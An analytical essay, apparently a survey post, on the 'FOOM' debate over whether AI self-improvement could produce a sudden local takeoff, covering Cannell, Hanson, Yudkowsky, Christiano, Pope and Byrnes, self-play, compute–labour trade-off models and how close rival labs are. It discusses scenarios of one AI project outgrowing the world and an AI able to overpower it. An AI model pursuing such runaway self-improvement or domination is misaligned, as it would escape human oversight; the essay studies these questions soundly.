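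A sudden gain could come from software, where Cannell's argument is weaker. In *Brain Efficiency*, an earlier post, Cannell reasoned that if the brain is near the practical limits, matching it will leave few further improvements for a hard takeoff. But hardware limits do not determine how well an algorithm uses the hardware. Cannell argues that a radically better algorithm probably doesn't exist, because evolution reached similar solutions in several separate lineages and researchers have since rediscovered them. Cannell calls this argument "softer and less quantitative", and mentions in a footnote possible improvements of a few orders of magnitude, but expects AI to need much of that just to reach a powerful general level.

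One commenter objected that Einstein was vastly more productive than an average person even though his brain had no more computing power, and asked why software could not improve further in the same way. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, because whoever makes a discovery first gets most of the credit. Of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, none seems to have been ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, so Cannell thinks human ability levels off. Still, the commenter's example shows that ability can vary a good deal with the same computing power. Even if human ability does level off, that is weak evidence about very different designs, because human brains are all small variations on one design.

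Another commenter expected people and AI systems working together to improve AI about a hundredfold (give or take a factor of ten) in 6 to 12 months before needing slow, expensive hardware changes. The first few generations would take a few months each, and each would be less than twice as good as the one before. A hundredfold gain would then need at least seven generations, so the later ones would have to come much faster.

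Cunningham and colleagues measured software progress and found that the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about five years, so the forecast is for progress at five to ten times the recent pace. The forecast gain amounts to two levels on Cannell's measure, spread over months. That would be an abrupt change for the world but too slow to count as FOOM.

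### Self-play and the supply of data

A training run also needs data, and people who expect FOOM have often used Go to argue that an AI can generate its own. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero needed only the rules and self-play. Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day.

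Cannell explains the same result as an ordinary effect of using more compute. AlphaZero trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, but it did not learn more from each game than people do. Cannell adds that a small, fast network can model Go almost perfectly, so most of a human brain's capacity does not help at the game. In the real world, larger networks keep making better predictions, so AI loses this advantage.

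Go also has two advantages that most work lacks: a computer can simulate it perfectly using almost no computing power, and the rules determine who has won. janus, who shared DragonGod's doubts about self-play outside Go, pointed out that nobody knows how to define a winning condition for an AI acting in the real world. A commenter on Cannell's post replied that AI had also beaten the best players of Dota 2, a much more complicated video game. Cannell answered that one cheap processor core can simulate Dota 2, and suggested driving as a better test.

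Since then, developers have found a large middle ground between Go and the open world, made up of tasks whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning on these tasks, a language model attempts a problem many times, the program checks its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The program might compare a number with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained this way without giving it worked examples. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

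Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero began as a network trained on human text. But the result weakens the claim that self-generated practice works only in games. Mathematics and programming are large fields, and AI research uses them more than any others. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

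AI research is only partly checkable in this sense. A program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new training method works for the largest models may require training a large model. In 2023 one LessWrong commenter imagined adding "design a better AI" to the tasks an AI practises on, and estimated that each attempt would cost more than $2 million and that a good design would take several thousand attempts. The commenter concluded that FOOM could not happen without far more compute.

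Several thousand such attempts would cost several billion dollars. That seemed prohibitive in 2023, but Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Money is no longer the main obstacle to such a search. The experiments still take time, and they must share chips with the AI systems that design them.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

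If AI takes over research, a company gains an enormous supply of labour while its stock of chips stays nearly the same for some weeks. What this does to the pace of progress depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which combines two inputs into one output. With equal weights it is

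output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. When ρ is negative, both are essential, and a shortage of either matters more the further ρ falls below zero. Suppose compute and labour both start at 1, so output is also 1, and labour then grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ), which is 2 times the original output when ρ = −1 and 32 times when ρ = −0.2.

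In this function, ρ must be above about −0.16 for unlimited labour to deliver the 78-fold speedup that FOOM requires, so a small error in ρ can change whether FOOM is possible. A better algorithm may also raise the ceiling on the speedup by letting researchers run the same experiment with less compute, which has the same effect as adding chips.

In 2025 Davidson argued that compute would probably not hold back a software-driven explosion until its later stages. Economists' estimates of ρ come mostly from industries where workers use machines to make goods, and Davidson doubted that these estimates apply to research with unlimited, very capable labour. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments and run them at a smaller scale. Davidson also noted that, as leading models have grown, companies have been able to run fewer experiments near full size, yet algorithms have kept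 improving.

The same year, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the trade-off between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour replaced compute easily when they counted all research compute alike, but hardly at all when they counted compute by how many experiments near the size of the leading models it could run. Data from four companies over eleven years cannot show which measure is right. That depends on whether small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave, which more data on wages and chips will not settle.

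Events inside the AI companies may be a better test. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. The company's spending on compute is growing more slowly, at about threefold a year. If progress speeds up nearly as much as the supply of artificial labour grows, compute is a weak constraint. A much smaller speedup would support the sceptics, although compute would not be the only possible cause, because agents also make mistakes and duplicate each other's work.

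Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains openly published language models, calls a loop with this kind of friction "lossy self-improvement": AI helps to build its successor, but part of each gain is lost. Erdil also expects slower progress than most people who forecast an explosion. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. An explosion could meet the 2029 deadline and still take a year or more, so the 20% is not a probability of FOOM.

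## Could one AI pull far ahead of everyone else?

A very fast rise in AI would still not be FOOM if many companies shared in it. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, has made this his main objection. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his prediction that the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade within the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years. But he expects the gains to spread across the world, and he doubts that one project could keep them to itself.

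### Why would one project outgrow the world?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over UberTool, a hypothetical company that Hanson invented. All its tools help to improve one another, and its founders tell investors that this will soon make it bigger than the rest of the economy. Hanson thought investors should doubt them, since ordinary companies also use their tools to make better tools. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to help the team with its next inventions. The inventions spread, but the laboratory never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better screens and text editing helped the team only a little. The team still relied mostly on their own brains, which none of the tools improved.

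Hanson came back to the question in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that everyone else is also trying to write better software, and that better software helps them too. He asked what would let one small project innovate faster than all of them together. If the project starts with a millionth of the world's capacity, it needs about twenty more doublings than everyone else to catch up. To do that in four weeks, it must double every 34 hours.

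Hanson also thought such a project would lose the revenue it needed to grow if it kept its improvements secret, but would let other people build on them if it sold them. This problem is smaller now than it looked in 2014, because AI companies sell the use of their models over the internet without handing over the weights. The leading projects are also no longer tiny. Starting from OpenAI's share of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, a project would need only about three doublings to match everyone else's combined. But AI chips are only one industry's machines, so the project's share of the world economy would be far smaller.

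Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks, and he thinks brains manage this with many specialised modules, which evolution refined one by one. On this view, a machine that innovates better than the whole world would need better versions of thousands of modules. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He compares people who expect FOOM to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

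Hanson made the point more bluntly in "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), writing that a general theory of intelligence would be much like a general theory of "betterness" and would probably not add much power. One commenter replied that all kinds of intelligent behaviour might share a mechanism, unlike better tea and better cars.

Language models have since given the commenter some support, because one training method improved translation, programming and mathematics together. In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson accepted that fairly simple designs with huge datasets had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, but noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. He also observed that they did practically nothing to improve themselves, which is no longer true now that AI does a good part of AI research. The success of simple methods is therefore evidence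 both for and against locality. One discovery can improve many of a project's abilities at once, which Hanson's picture of separate modules makes unlikely, but rivals can copy one simple discovery more easily than a thousand small ones.

### How big are the steps?

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large packages instead of many small ones. A team that found a large enough lump could jump far ahead. According to research on innovation, most of the value usually comes from small improvements, though Hanson accepts nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. He makes another exception for emulations, computer copies of individual human brains. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the first working one could bring a sudden gain.

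Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero had settled the debate in his favour, because its success without human knowledge of Go looked nothing like Hanson's hypothesis. Hanson replied in a 2018 post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two big advances in a row would have impressed him more. He also proposed a test, since Yudkowsky had asked what could change his mind short of the world ending. Large advances should attract more citations than small ones, so if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. In most fields, citations follow nearly the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the field's average, and Hanson expected machine learning to follow it too.

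The test has two weaknesses. Hanson himself added a few days later that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, in which case every field would produce the same curve, however large its biggest advance. Citations also measure a paper's influence on other researchers, which reveals little about how far a machine's abilities jump. A commenter gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many small improvements added nothing to the explosive yield until the finished device produced 22 kilotons.

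Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the same kind of threshold. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any powerful AI to come first and to change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that earlier versions would exist but not that they would matter. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, he wrote, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Christiano replied in a later discussion that new things do sometimes become possible suddenly, but that a prototype seldom has much effect until a large organisation has spent years improving it. The first Flyer supports both views, since it crossed a threshold in 1903 but aeroplanes carried very few people for years afterwards.

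*What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) argues that the FOOM scenario combines several rare things: advances that come in very large jumps, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a commenter suspected that the first two go together, because an AI able to improve itself would probably advance both suddenly and broadly. If they always did, the chance of all three would be one in a hundred.

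By 2021 Yudkowsky was claiming that events had supported his views more than Hanson's. He has a good case on the timing of AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several, which looks badly wrong in 2026. Yudkowsky can also fairly say that simple methods went further than Hanson's account of modules would suggest. Neither point tests locality, because no project has yet outgrown the rest of the world. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable trend in the next few years, and another commenter objected that the 2008 debate's predictions were too loose to score.

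### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known precedent for a sudden lead is our own species. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology", yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection favoured brains that could chip hand axes and outwit other people, and those same brains could later build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a design can add many abilities at once. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* uses the comparison to support a more modest claim, that an AI would not need unlimited powers to have the kind of advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees.

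Christiano thinks the example is misleading because evolution did not select for usefulness. A process can steadily improve the quality it selects for while other qualities change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to grow more steadily in AI. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said it explained why AI might develop differently from evolution, but not why it would follow the particular smooth curve Christiano predicts. He conceded that current training methods, which learn shallow patterns from enormous datasets, might progress somewhat more smoothly than evolution did.

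A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* used the human precedent to challenge Cannell, asking why efficient brains and smooth returns to computing power would rule out a sudden lead for AI when they did not rule one out for humans over other animals. Any good argument against FOOM should explain what was different about the human case.

Hanson's explanation is that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Once a species shares enough, each generation can add to what the last one knew, so a small difference in brains can have a huge effect. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces this explanation among fifteen reasons for doubting a local explosion. The passage gives each reason only a clause, and a reader complained, with Muehlhauser's agreement, that the works Hanson cites support his assertions less strongly than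 he implies. Quintin Pope later developed the explanation from culture much more fully.

### Pope's account of the human jump

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* won first prize in the foundation Open Philanthropy's contest for essays on AI. Its opening part, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, compares learning within an animal's lifetime with learning through evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation. Natural selection changes those slightly, and so shapes how animals learn.

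Pope roughly estimates the waste. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts twenty years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes. Once our ancestors could pass on a worthwhile share of their learning, their abilities were bound to rise sharply, even if their brains were improving no faster than before.

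AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, so they waste far less learning than evolution did. To waste as much, they would have to train millions of small models, delete each one after billions of steps, and keep only a slight adjustment to the design of the next batch. They do start each new model from scratch, but Pope thinks little would change if they could reuse the old runs, because each leading model uses so much more computing power than the one before. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing them would not bring a billionfold gain.

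Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI could speed up AI research or collect the data it needs to learn a new skill, for example by running its own biology experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, since neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the last. Vinding makes a related case in "Chimps, Humans, and AI: A Deceptive Analogy". Vinding's *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* treats a mind's own abilities as a fairly modest part of what lets people achieve their goals, alongside a vast collection of other tools. On that view, a cleverer mind without those tools would not outmatch a civilisation that has them by as much as humans outmatch chimpanzees.

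The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He objected that understanding why something happened once is a poor reason to stop using it as evidence, and that such a rule would exclude most historical comparisons. He also found Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff very similar to human culture, since an AI that helps to train other AIs resembles people teaching people. He added that sceptics would surely have cited evolution as support if it had produced civilisation slowly and steadily over millions of years, so the opposite result should count against them.

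Pope replied with a point about probability in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. The human jump is evidence for a general tendency towards such jumps only if it was more likely with that tendency than without it. In symbols, the odds in favour of the tendency change by the factor

P(jump | tendency) / P(jump | no tendency)

Pope thinks culture made the jump nearly certain either way, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds stay the same. For someone who thinks culture alone had an 80% chance of producing the jump, the odds are multiplied by at most 1.25. At 10%, the factor could be as high as 10. The same formula applies to Mowshowitz's last point. A slow rise would have been strong evidence against a general tendency, but if a slow rise was very unlikely either way, not seeing one is only weak evidence for the tendency.

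The dispute therefore depends on whether culture explains the whole jump, and Pope is too confident that it does. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that animals pass things on in many ways besides genes, including teaching, prenatal hormones and, for beavers, dams. If evolution repeatedly produced ways around the bottleneck, it is strange that only one species gained so much. Human culture may still be special, since beavers inherit dams but not a growing body of knowledge about them. But something about human brains probably made that culture possible, and this could be Yudkowsky's small change with large effects. Another commenter asked why farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups, when both already had culture.

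Pope does show that the precedent's best-known number doesn't carry over to AI. The rise of humans was sudden compared with evolution because nearly everything animals learned had been lost with each generation, and AI developers have no equivalent loss to repair. Another difference matters for locality. The human lead over chimpanzees kept growing because chimpanzees could not copy human discoveries, whereas AI companies can hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and study each other's products.

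### A design that nobody has found yet

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, accepted much of Pope's account but proposed a different source of sudden progress. In a comment on Pope's post, he wrote that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero could also keep improving by itself. The language models of 2023 could not, so the first team to make this "autonomous learning" work in a general system might see that system's abilities rise sharply within days.

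Another commenter agreed that an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, with a far larger memory, would produce an extremely hard FOOM. At one word fragment per second, 10 trillion fragments of training text amount to about 317,000 years of experience. But this commenter saw no reason for the ability to arrive all at once, and expected early versions to be clumsy and improve gradually. Pope added that autonomous learning, like self-play, works only where a system can tell its good work from bad.

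Events since then have mostly matched the commenter's forecast. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks began as one useful technique among several and spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the method behind R1-Zero in January 2025. OpenAI therefore had a public lead of about four months in a major advance in self-teaching.

Byrnes does not think these models are what he was describing. His January 2025 review of the sharp left turn debate still treats autonomous learning as central, meaning that a system must generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them without limit. In "Foom & Doom 1" (June 2025), he argues that language models will not reach superintelligence but that a different, more brain-like design eventually will. He cites the human brain as evidence that a fairly simple learning method can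 master almost any subject on little power. Once researchers understand that method, he expects them to need very little further work to get from an unimpressive system to a vastly superhuman one, so the jump could happen before the AI had improved itself at all.

This is a stronger case for FOOM than the seed AI argument because it avoids the obstacles sceptics usually raise. A design that needs few chips does not have to wait for a giant training run, and a small group could own everything needed to build it. But no one has such a design. The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, but people take decades to become experts, and we can't infer from biology how abruptly engineers will go from a poor imitation of the brain to a good one. Needing few chips would also make the design easier for a second group to build. To keep its lead, the first group would have to finish before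 anyone else found or stole the idea.

### Many strong systems

After its opening point about diminishing returns, DragonGod's "Why I'm Sceptical of Foom" argues that anyone trying to pull far ahead would face powerful rivals. The post claims that human ability varies so widely that a median person may be closer to a rock than to the best physicists at inventing general relativity. It also claims that specialised programs beat general ones at their own speciality when both have the same computing power. DragonGod therefore expects many governments and companies to have powerful specialised AI by the time superhuman agents arrive, and argues that dominating such a world would take an enormous amount of intelligence. DragonGod doubts that a human mind in a chimpanzee's body could easily take over even a tribe of chimpanzees.

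A commenter thought that most of this did not count against FOOM. The claim that human ability varies widely rests partly on chess ratings, which compare players with each other and have no natural zero. Current skill is also a poor measure of potential, because a person who has never played chess may be no better than a chimpanzee today but will be far better after a few days of lessons. Losing to a specialised chess program does not stop a general AI from improving itself. The commenter said that a world of many capable actors is simply what happens if FOOM does not occur.

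The commenter is right about speed, because DragonGod assumes years or decades of continuous progress before superhuman agents appear, which is the point in dispute. The last two claims are stronger as arguments against locality, because the ability an AI needs to dominate rises as everyone else's tools improve. An AI that could overpower the world of 2020 might be only one of several competitors in a world full of strong systems. But specialised tools are a limited defence, since a general AI can use them too, as DragonGod acknowledges in the case of chess.

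### How close the rivals are

Hanson observed in 2022 that the best AI systems were close together, and this is still true in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese developers and trail by some months. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the most advanced project can do more than any public product. Outsiders cannot measure that hidden lead well, but it does not seem to belong to one company, since in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT faster than most computer scientists had thought possible.

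A lead of a few months matters more the faster AI progresses. Suppose the second company is three months behind when the leader's AI takes over its research, and neither copies the other. At ten times the recent pace, the leader needs about seven months to make six years of ordinary progress. When the follower's AI takes over its own research three months later, the leader is less than halfway through but already two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead. If the leader needs only four weeks for the same progress, it finishes two months before the follower starts.

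Close competition today is therefore good evidence against a year-long local takeoff but poor evidence against a month-long one. The same is true of rivals' ability to copy. DeepSeek's four months were quick for ordinary research but would have been far too slow in a FOOM.
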